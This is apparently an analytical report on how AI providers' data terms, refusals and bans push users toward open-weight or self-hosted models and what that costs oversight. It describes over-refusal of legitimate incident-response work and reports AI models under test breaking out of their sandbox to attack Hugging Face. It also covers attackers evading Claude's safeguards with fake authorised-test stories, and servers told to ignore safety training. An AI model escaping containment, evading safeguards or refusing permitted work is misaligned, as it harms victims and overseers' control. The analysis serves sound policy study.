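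The 11 percent figure is low for a company's strongest model, since business customers have usually preferred the best one available. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) also describes less demand than expected. The figure may be low partly because Fable 5 was off the market for some of the period. If it covers all spending since the launch, about 75 days, customers could not buy the model for a quarter of that time, and its share on the days when they could would be nearer 15 percent.

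The analysts and investors Zhao cites mostly blame the price, and say that older models were good enough for most business tasks. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, also named the data-retention rules as an obstacle. The article attributes these rules to the Trump administration, confusing them with the export controls the government imposed in June. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention itself that same month, citing safety reasons. Kharazian's remark is the most direct statement from anyone with spending data that the retention rule reduced demand, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much.

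### Where the demand went

The evidence is strongest for customers moving from Fable 5 to another Claude model, Opus 5. Anthropic released Opus 5, which is smaller and cheaper, in late July, and within a month businesses on Ramp were spending more on it than on Fable 5. Opus 5 is not on Anthropic's list of Covered Models, so customers can use it under ZDR. Companies could have chosen it for its price or its data terms, and the spending figures don't show which. The reason matters little for oversight, because Anthropic can still see about as much as it could in May.

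OpenAI probably gained as well. Customers who moved for the data terms could get ZDR there too, if OpenAI approved them. Zhao reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35 percent since the start of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, after it released GPT-5.6 at a price well below Fable 5's. Some of this growth came from new work and some from the discounts of late July, so the total is an upper limit on the revenue OpenAI took from Anthropic, and probably far above the true amount.

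The evidence for hosted open-weight models is weaker, because their traffic was already growing quickly before June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 around the time Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. A customer who tried GLM-5.2 that week might have been replacing Fable 5, looking for lower prices or just curious.

There is only anecdotal evidence of companies moving work to their own machines. Haitham Mengad, the startup founder who began to see open models as an alternative when Fable 5 disappeared, also told Hürriyet Daily News that Fable was a "game-changing model" and compared it to a drug. His comments describe a change of mind but don't establish that he moved any work, let alone to his own server. Reporters sought out people like him because they had something to say about the shutdown, so even several such stories would not show how common these moves were.

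### Why the dates make causes hard to separate

Each change in Anthropic's terms coincided with something else that could have moved customers.

| Date in 2026 | Change in data terms or access | What else changed around then |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 30-day retention for Fable 5 | A new, expensive model went on sale |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | GLM-5.2 appeared, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 |
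| 1 July | Fable 5 restored | GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 reached the market within weeks |
| 1 September | Temporary ZDR offered | Fable 5.1 went on sale at a lower cost |
| 23 November | Public beta of EFS | Fable 5.2 had been on sale for two weeks |

When Anthropic relaxed the retention rule in September, it also cut its price for text that a model has already processed and stored, which is a large expense for agents that reread the same files many times. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25 percent less than Fable 5 for typical work, and up to about 45 percent less for work that relies heavily on agents.

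Later figures do not show which change mattered. Kharazian reports that in October the share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points while OpenAI's share stayed flat. Yet spending on tokens rose only 0.5 percent at Anthropic and 2.1 percent at OpenAI. The average price per token across the market fell 21 percent in a month. If Anthropic's prices fell by as much, its customers bought about 27 percent more tokens for almost the same money, so use could have recovered with little change in spending. Kharazian also reports that the share of spending on the strongest models rose slightly, from 67.7 to 69.5 percent. But that group includes Opus and two OpenAI models, so its share could have grown even if Fable's did not.

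Anthropic could estimate the retention rule's effect much better from its own records. The rule affected only customers with zero data retention (ZDR), while the price, the shutdown and the arrival of rival models also affected customers on standard terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of standard customers and 30 percent of ZDR customers had adopted Anthropic's previous top model within two months, and that 20 percent and 5 percent then adopted Fable 5. Adoption among standard customers halved for reasons other than the rule. If the same reasons had halved adoption among ZDR customers, it would have fallen to 15 percent. The further drop of ten points, to 5 percent, would be a reasonable estimate of the rule's effect.

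In September, everyone got the price cut but only eligible ZDR customers got their old data terms back, which allows a second test. If their adoption then caught up with other customers', the data terms had probably been holding it back. The estimate would be imperfect because banks and hospitals may react to a high price differently from startups. It would also measure only how many customers avoided Fable 5, not what they used instead.

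### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A restriction on use can also drive away a very large customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any limits. Arab News reports in *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) that the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026. DW treats the June export order as an escalation of the same conflict. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court let the designation stand, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

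OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks at the end of February, so another closed provider was ready to take over at least some of the work. The US military turned to a commercial supplier even though few organisations are better able to run open-weight models. It has its own data centres and engineers and a strong interest in secrecy. The case is weak evidence about ordinary customers, because the government also used the law against Anthropic, and defence contractors had to respond to the designation whatever they thought of the company's limits.

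### Regional blocks in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other places where it did not offer its service. Alibaba, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and other Chinese companies offered free tokens and help switching to their models. Azure customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned by businesses in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate.

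Unlike a retention rule, these blocks don't give customers the option to accept the terms and stay. Close to 100 percent of those who obey leave, so where they go matters more than how many leave. When a Shanghai software company moved from GPT-4 to Alibaba's hosted service, OpenAI could no longer read its prompts, but Alibaba could. Whether that counts as a loss of safety visibility depends on what Alibaba looks for and whom it would tell.

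Others used fraudulent accounts to get around the restrictions. Anthropic traced 24,000 such accounts to three Chinese AI developers, which were using Claude even though Anthropic did not sell it in China. The accounts' operators wanted Claude's answers as training material, so a lower-quality open-weight model would not have met their needs. Anthropic knew less about who they were than it would have known about honest customers, but it found them because it could still read their requests.

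### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-designed study of a sudden loss of access is *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which examines Italy's ChatGPT ban. On 31 March 2023, the country's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. The study compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Because the ban applied only to Italy, changes that affected programmers everywhere would cancel out in the comparison.

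Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, searches for tools that bypass internet blocks increased, and so did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. This suggests that many people lost two days finding a way back to ChatGPT, though the effect on output may not be reliable. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two economists, examined more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

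The evidence on bypass tools matters more for oversight, because Italians who used them to reach ChatGPT in April 2023 were still sending prompts to OpenAI. The company could check those prompts and close accounts, even if it believed the users were in another country. Using a bypass tool was also much the easiest option then, since the open-weight models that people could run at home were far worse than ChatGPT. A user who lost access in June 2026 could download GLM-5.2 and, with enough hardware, run a model that came close to the best closed models on several tests. The Italian result shows how hard users will try to keep a service they like, but it probably understates how many would now replace it with an open-weight model.

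## Refusals and content limits as a reason to leave

A refusal blocks one request but doesn't close the account, so the customer can take that task elsewhere and keep paying the provider for everything else. A customer seems to have done this in the best-documented case of work moving to a self-hosted model because of a refusal.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The attacker then collected access credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack in many thousands of small actions. Hugging Face detected it through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out real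 threats from the daily security alerts.

The responders now had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to know what the attacker had reached. They wanted AI agents to read it, and first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The requests were full of real attack commands and malicious code, which the models needed to analyse the attack. The providers' safety guardrails blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's words, the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

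The team switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. Its agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face said a second benefit was that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. It would have had that benefit even if no provider had refused, so a company in its position might keep such work in-house after the refusals stop.

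Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was sharing its experience with the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He said that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged, and that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". Forlini notes that Delangue's business depends on open models.

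Few companies could have done the same during an attack. Hugging Face had the hardware, and its business is hosting models. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a smaller firm could manage with a 27-billion-parameter model or would be helpless without a large server. The switch covered only one task, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that Hugging Face stopped using closed models for other work.

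OpenAI (2026) published its own account five days later. The attackers were OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with the usual classifiers switched off, so they did not face the guardrails that the defenders had met. The models broke out of the test environment to steal the answers from Hugging Face's database. By the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had begun its analysis with open models. OpenAI then accepted Hugging Face into its programme for vetted defenders and began helping its staff use OpenAI's models. OpenAI had an obvious reason to be generous, but the result was closer to gaining a customer than to losing one.

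The move also reduced oversight only slightly. Hugging Face's staff could see everything the model did, outside forensic specialists joined the investigation, and the company reported the attack to the police and the public. A provider would have learned something about the attack if it had accepted the log, but its guardrails had rejected the log before the move.

The incident quickly led to an argument about policy. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". He also cited a claim, which SiliconANGLE (2026) traced to one developer, that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to handle. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused.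 This is true if no American open-weight model could have done the job, which nobody seems to have tested.

### Vetted access for defenders

Other defenders besides Hugging Face also met refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models, though it gives no figure. Anthropic deliberately accepts many such refusals. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". An October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, adds that anyone may still use these models to review code or sort security alerts, but that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Hugging Face's alert system did the permitted kind of work, but its investigation was much closer to malware analysis.

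Both companies' main remedy is to check the person instead of the text. The same attack log can come from a defender or a criminal, so knowing who sent it lets a provider make decisions that a classifier can't. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, five months before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* promised defenders less friction but still prohibited creating malware and testing systems without authorisation. By April, Anthropic had a programme for vetted professionals and another, Project Glasswing, for organisations that secure the most critical software.

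The table shows the tiers as they stood in the autumn. Anthropic's tiers come from a later version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI's come from its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | None by default | Two days |
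| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on a company's own or a client's systems | 75 | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | — | — |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Developing and testing exploits | — | — |

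An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration details and confirm that they replace access keys at least every seven days, which limits the damage a stolen key can do. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

Access tiers can make a large difference to how many requests OpenAI's models complete. In OpenAI's test of requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete about three out of 200 on ordinary terms and four under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, would complete 190, and its predecessor about 115. Daybreak Blue removes the separate classifiers but completes only one more request, so the model's own training accounted for nearly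 all the refusals on this test. However, these requests are much more aggressive than Hugging Face's log analysis, and OpenAI recommends Blue for incident response. The test doesn't measure how often either tier would block a responder.

Few figures on take-up are public. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed the checks. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) put Project Glasswing at about 150 organisations in June. Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are running late because of high demand, but does not give the number of members or rejected applicants. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect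 essential services, but that sum does not measure how many defenders have accepted.

Even the fastest target, two days, is too slow for a company already under attack. Defenders therefore have to apply ahead of time, just as Hugging Face advised them to prepare an open-weight model ahead of time. Companies that do neither will have neither option during an attack. Companies that plan ahead will often choose to apply, because applying is far cheaper than buying a server.

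Anthropic warns that even approved members may run into refusals and blocks on permitted work. A security firm needs a second approval before it uses its access for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a customer prompt the model directly. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about countries where a government might compel a member to hand over its access. A security company in one of these groups may have to use an open-weight model for the blocked work, even if it is willing to identify itself.

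Vetted access can solve the refusal problem, but it reduces privacy. In April, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic still requires members to accept data retention by default, except those that already have its permission to use Fable or Mythos models without it. A company like Hugging Face would get its log analysed, but the log and any credentials in it would normally be stored on another company's machines for a time. This arrangement improves oversight because the provider now knows who the defender is and keeps a record of the defender's most dangerous requests. Previously, it blocked such requests and annoyed the customer.

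### How people rate a refusal

Stefan Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena to study refusals among a broader group than people investigating break-ins. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 pairs of answers. He hand-labelled examples and trained a classifier on them to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those in which the model lacked the ability or the information.

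Users chose an ethical refusal about a quarter as often as an ordinary answer. The gap was smaller when the prompt asked for something plainly sensitive, such as illegal content, and when the refusal was longer and addressed the user's request. People seem to mind a refusal most when they think their request was harmless.

Experiments have tested the wording of refusals more directly. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. A response that gave general information but omitted the usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participant's reason for wanting the information made almost no difference. In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared styles of refusal. Participants found a brief refusal without reasons the most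 frustrating, and generally liked one that steered them towards something the model could do.

None of this measures whether users leave. A Chatbot Arena visitor has a second answer on the screen and can choose it with one click, while a paying customer has to find another model and move at least some work to it. Each vote also covers a single prompt, while a customer judges the service as a whole. Suppose a model's ordinary answers win 40 percent of votes and its refusals win 10 percent. If a customer gets refusals on 2 percent of requests, the average win rate falls from 40 to 39.4 percent, which nobody would notice. If a security researcher gets them on 60 percent of requests, it falls to 22 percent. The same dislike of refusals could therefore make the service useless to the researcher and still leave the first customer content.

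Chatbot Arena's visitors also came to test models, and some presumably typed in provocative prompts to see what would happen. They had no project that depended on the answer. The penalty could therefore be larger or smaller than among paying customers.

A provider could use its own records to estimate how many customers leave because of blocked requests. If a classifier blocks requests that score above 0.80, requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, but only the second is blocked. Suppose 5 percent of customers with requests just below the cut-off stop using the service within a month, compared with 6 percent of those just above it. The block would have caused about one in a hundred customers to leave. The comparison would still miss a customer who, like Hugging Face, kept the account but moved one task elsewhere.

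### Safety filters among hobbyists' complaints

People who already run their own models can explain what attracted them. Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for such people, starting with 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers kept 23 relevant to their questions. They then chose from the most-discussed threads, excluding those only about closed models or particular hardware. Their findings on why people adopt open models come from 55 posts.

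One researcher read the discussions and labelled passages by theme. The table lists the themes that come closest to motives for running a model at home.

| Theme | Labelled passages | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkering | 284 | Building tools and learning how models work |
| Cost | 144 | Free use of hardware one already owns |
| Privacy | 129 | Keeping patient records or code at home |
| Role-play | 42 | Interactive fiction, much of it erotic |
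| Censorship | 34 | Models that won't write certain things |
| Independence | 28 | Avoiding reliance on one company |
| Robustness | 28 | Updates that break a working prompt |
| Offline use | 18 | Answers without an internet connection |

Complaints about censorship came up about a quarter as often as privacy. Adding role-play, where filters are a frequent obstacle, brings the total to 76, still well below privacy or cost. But these are counts of remarks in selected threads, and some of the remarks give reasons not to leave. The largest group under "cost" concerns economies of scale and includes a member's calculation that a laptop would have to run at full load for six years to pay for itself. The privacy theme includes the remark that casual users care more about convenience. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper reports both 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with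 14,813 comments.

The counts therefore can't show which motives mattered most, but they make it unlikely that filters were the main subject, even among people unusually hostile to them. Some members called the filters "paternalistic", and one compared a model limited for safety to a dull knife. These members wanted uncensored models mostly for horror stories and erotic role-play. Lee and colleagues also found members who used a local model for sensitive material and ChatGPT for quick answers, so even in this group some people had moved only part of their use.

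The posts contain little direct evidence of people quitting a closed service. The software put only 89 of the 52,518 posts in a topic called "ChatGPT alternatives". The researchers selected one of these, whose writer had cancelled a GPT-4 account that day and was looking for a replacement. Other threads must contain similar stories, but most members wrote about what they were building rather than the services they had left.

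### AI Dungeon's filter of 2021

One content filter did visibly drive many users away. AI Dungeon, from the Utah startup Latitude, is a text game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. In 2021 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Tom Simonite reported that May in *Wired* (*It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*) that OpenAI's monitoring had found some players getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and Latitude introduced a filter in late April.

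The filter worked badly. Players reported that it flagged a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". They also learned that Latitude's staff might read private stories that the filter flagged, and many had written things they considered intimate. Some players cancelled their subscriptions, but they could have been angry about either the blocked text or the loss of privacy.

Alternatives appeared within weeks. NovelAI, a subscription service that former AI Dungeon players helped build, opened in June 2021. It ran open-weight models from the research group EleutherAI on its own servers and promised to encrypt stored stories. KoboldAI, a free program, let players run similar models on their own or rented computers. There is no reliable count of how many players left AI Dungeon or how many moved to each alternative.

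A hosted model was probably more practical for most of them than running one themselves. EleutherAI's GPT-J, released that June, has six billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 12 gigabytes of memory, more than most gaming graphics cards had. NovelAI's customers needed only a browser. In the break-even formula, they count as leavers who went to a third-party host, not as self-hosters.

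The difference mattered less than usual for oversight. Before the filter, OpenAI could see enough of the game's traffic to discover the abuse. Once a player moved to NovelAI, OpenAI could no longer see their stories, and NovelAI had designed its storage so that it couldn't read them either. NovelAI could still close an account, but without readable text it would have had little basis for doing so. Some of the people OpenAI had wanted to stop were presumably among those who left, which kept their material off OpenAI's models but also meant that OpenAI's monitoring could no longer find them.

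AI Dungeon's players were easy to lose for reasons that don't apply to most businesses. They had no software to rewrite, and the filter interrupted the one thing they paid for. They could also accept a weaker model, since a clumsy paragraph does less harm in a game than in a contract. Demirer and colleagues' OpenRouter data suggest that role-play users could still accept weaker models in 2025. A six-billion-parameter model was demanding to run in 2021, but a compressed one now runs on many ordinary laptops.

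### Whom refusals move, and what would keep them

Refusals are most likely to drive away people whose normal work looks like misuse, while someone who uses Claude for spreadsheets may go months without one. Security teams are the clearest example. They get refusals often, sometimes when an hour's delay is expensive, and some already have machines that can run a large model. But they also have good reasons to want the strongest models, so they will probably move only the blocked tasks to open-weight models. Writers of erotic or violent fiction have fewer reasons to stay, because the limit affects nearly everything they want to do and a cheap model is often good enough.

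People who want a model's help with a crime also get refused, and some turn to open-weight models that others have modified to stop refusing. A provider that wants to keep its lawful customers has to make changes that don't also help this group.

More accurate filters are best at keeping users when the blocked text was plainly harmless. A filter that could recognise a reference to a laptop would not have made AI Dungeon less safe. The experiments suggest that a fuller explanation or a partial answer may also keep some users, though neither would have helped Hugging Face, which needed the whole log analysed.

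Another compromise is to send a blocked request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does. That model is Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The customer may get an answer, and Anthropic keeps the request on its own service. But Opus 4.8 had its own cyber safeguards, which defenders needed approval to relax, so an incident responder could be refused again.

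Vetted access should keep more security teams from leaving, because it lifts refusals for verified defenders while keeping them for everyone else. The users likely to leave will then increasingly be those who can't get approval or won't ask for it. Some will be independent researchers in ineligible countries, or firms with military clients. Others will avoid the identity check because they intend the misuse it is meant to prevent.

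Refining refusals will not keep customers who also object to how providers handle their data. Hugging Face valued keeping stolen credentials on its own machines, and AI Dungeon's players didn't want staff reading their stories. To keep customers like these, a provider would also have to change its data terms, but in the programmes that relax refusals for defenders, providers mostly ask them to accept more data retention.

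## Misuse and unmonitored models: who leaves to avoid being watched

A fraudster has more reason than an ordinary customer to avoid a provider that keeps records. Providers can't count the fraudsters who have left, because their logs cover only people who still use the service. The outside evidence comes from altered models that people share, servers on the open internet, and attackers' own machines.

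### Models altered to stop refusing

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted open-weight language models that people had altered, probably to weaken or remove their refusals. The study searched Hugging Face for repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "no-filter" or "roleplay". After filtering out image generators and other unrelated software, it found 8,608 repositories, usually holding one model each, from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025.

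A keyword search gives only a rough count of altered models. "Roleplay" also picks up models made for interactive fiction, some of which may refuse as often as any other, and the search would miss an altered model with an ordinary name. Sokhansanj therefore gave 50 requests, most of them harmful, to 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80 percent of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. The test didn't check whether the answers would have worked.

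People had downloaded the altered models 43.1 million times, not counting 837 repositories with no figures. A single ordinary model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had nearly as many downloads by then, at 38.4 million. The altered models made up about 0.4 percent of all models on Hugging Face.

These figures don't show how quickly downloads grew, because Hugging Face publishes download counts only for the past month and for all time. In the study, the number of altered models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, and growth had slowed by September 2025. Growth then seems to have picked up again. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered in one particular way, up from about 600 in 2024. New software had made this kind of alteration much easier.

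More models don't necessarily mean more users. One account had published 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories, and the five most popular accounts received about 61 percent of all downloads. Download counts measure use as poorly here as they do for ordinary models, and they don't show whether a refusal or a ban made the downloader leave a provider.

The study helps estimate the self-hosting share in the break-even formula. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, so people who want such a model usually have to run it themselves. The self-hosting share among these users is therefore probably close to 100 percent, though the leaving share is unknown. Most of them also give up a lot of capability. The most common size for these models was about eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good gaming graphics card but far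 smaller than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

There are only anecdotes about what people do with these models. NPR found several accounts on X that had used them to make pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, one member recommended alteration software to another who wanted help with scam calls. NPR's interviewees also described lawful uses, such as security research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. Bengio and colleagues likewise report many documented cases of criminal use of AI in general, but little systematic data on how common it is.

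### Self-hosted servers on the open internet

Some people who run their own models leave them open to strangers. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but a user can open it to the internet by changing a setting. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned for such servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*.

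Many of the servers were short-lived, and 36 percent appeared in the scan only once. About 23,000 persistent servers produced most of the activity. The most common models were versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, mostly small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Nearly half the servers advertised that their models could use tools, which let a model run code or operate other software.

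The share with visible signs of harmful use depends on the definition. At least 201 servers, or about 0.1 percent, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. The researchers call this a lower bound because they could read the instructions on only some servers. Using a broader definition, they judged that 7.5 percent of the instructions they could read might enable harm, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026). They could read instructions for roughly a quarter of the models, so those flagged make up about 2 percent of all the models scanned. The rate among the other three-quarters could be higher or lower.

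These are signs of what someone set a model up to do. The scan didn't record what people asked the models, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the ones with alarming instructions, or whether people misused the others, for example to write phishing emails.

The sample is also limited to people who left a server open, in many cases presumably by mistake. It excludes every company that secured its server properly, and it would exclude any criminal who did the same, so the 7.5 percent can't serve as an estimate for self-hosted models in general.

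Open servers also matter because a person banned from ChatGPT could use one without buying hardware. SentinelOne warns that attackers can run spam or phishing work on these machines while the owner pays for the electricity. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, the company's research director, told Reuters that people were clearly using this capacity, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". A law firm that moves its harmless work to its own server and forgets to secure it would reduce oversight by much more than its own departure would, because outsiders could use the server too. The misuse would also be hard to stop, since more than half of the servers were on consumer and telecom networks, and the researchers couldn't determine the network type for nearly a fifth.

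### The claim that banned state groups moved

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, wrote that after closed providers banned state-sponsored attackers, "they simply moved their research to self-hosted, unconstrained models". Talos doesn't name any group or describe any incident. It makes the claim in passing, in an article about how refusals slow down security teams such as Hugging Face's.

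Talos points out that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 already refuse far less than leading American models, so a state agency may not need one altered to refuse less. This makes it plausible that a group would move to open-weight models to avoid being watched, but it isn't evidence that one did.

OpenAI's account of the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi provides the closest first-hand support. The campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused a user's request to help plan it. The user's reports described wider operations that systematically used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with open-weight models on local machines. One report claimed 300 people worked on these operations in one province. If the reports were accurate, this was a large state programme that no closed provider could monitor.

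Even so, it doesn't match what Talos described. The reports mention local models while the user still had a ChatGPT account, so OpenAI's ban can't have led the operation to adopt them. An operation on this scale might also have chosen local models for secrecy or cost, whatever OpenAI's rules were.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) contains a weaker hint. The users of a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and malware, and also asked it what else they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI banned the accounts but couldn't confirm whether the users carried out the plan or which model they chose.

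Talos's own advice could move some alarming activity out of providers' sight even if no attackers left. Among other things, Talos suggests that security teams keep using closed models but automatically send each refused prompt to a less restricted model they control. The provider would still see the request it refused, but not the answer or what the team asked next. If many teams did this, more attack code would pass through unmonitored models, and nearly all of the increase would come from defenders.

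### Banned users who stayed or came back

Providers' reports contain clearer examples of the opposite behaviour.

| Actor | What the provider did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", a Russian influence operation | OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 | It returned to ChatGPT and apparently used other companies' tools for video |
| "A2Z", an influence operation | OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 | Anthropic found the same actor on Claude |
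| "Nine—emdash Line", possibly Chinese | OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts in 2025 | Some of its accounts on X kept posting |
| Xanthorox, an AI tool for criminals | Google disabled the accounts behind it | Unknown |

In the A2Z case, an actor used two closed providers, but may have been on both before OpenAI acted. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published details of its own investigation. The evidence is weaker for Nine—emdash Line. In a case study on technology and tariffs, OpenAI describes a later network of ChatGPT accounts with links to an X account that posted some of the same images of the Philippine president. OpenAI considers this insufficient to prove a connection.

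Buyers of Xanthorox were trying to avoid monitoring. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), its sellers advertised a "privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and phishing messages. Google found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, so customers who believed they had a private model were sending some of their prompts to Google. Google concluded that criminals were struggling to develop their own models and relied on established ones instead.

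Getting back onto a hosted service has also become easier. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described software that opens accounts automatically, gets past bot checks, and spreads requests across many accounts so that no single one looks unusual. One group linked to China was pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts this way. Attackers also exploited free trials, so a new account could cost them almost nothing.

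A ban costs these users the price of another account, which is far less than the price of a server. Because they can return under new accounts, the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the number of people banned. Some of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 could belong to the same returning operators, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many.

Other people steal access to monitored models. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which used customers' stolen credentials to reach Microsoft's hosted AI services. The group sold this access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The buyers paid for stolen access to a monitored service even though open-weight image models that could run on a home computer had been available for more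 than two years. They may have wanted better images or found it easier.

All these cases come from companies that could see the activity, so they can't be used to estimate how many banned users leave. Suppose a provider bans 100 criminal groups. Sixty move to their own models, 30 return unnoticed under new names, and 10 return and are caught. The provider's next report would contain 10 returns and no departures, although most of the groups had left. Anthropic's reports likewise cover operations that tried to use Claude, so a group that has stopped trying can't appear in them. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, calling its section on Chinese government users a "limited snapshot" of their use of AI.

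### What attackers' own machines show

Security companies sometimes find the computers from which attackers work. These can reveal which models a group uses whether or not any provider noticed.

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had left their AI systems openly accessible on web servers. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a *Wired* article, reports that all four attacked organisations between May and August. One group, working in Spanish and English, compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting healthcare in Argentina. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

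CrowdStrike's findings are better evidence than a provider's report because they didn't depend on Anthropic detecting anything. All four groups got round the models' safeguards, often by presenting their attacks as authorised security tests. Inventing a cover story takes less work than setting up a private model, and it lets the attacker keep using the stronger model. It's unclear from the summary who ran the DeepSeek models, so even that part of the work may have gone through a hosting provider.

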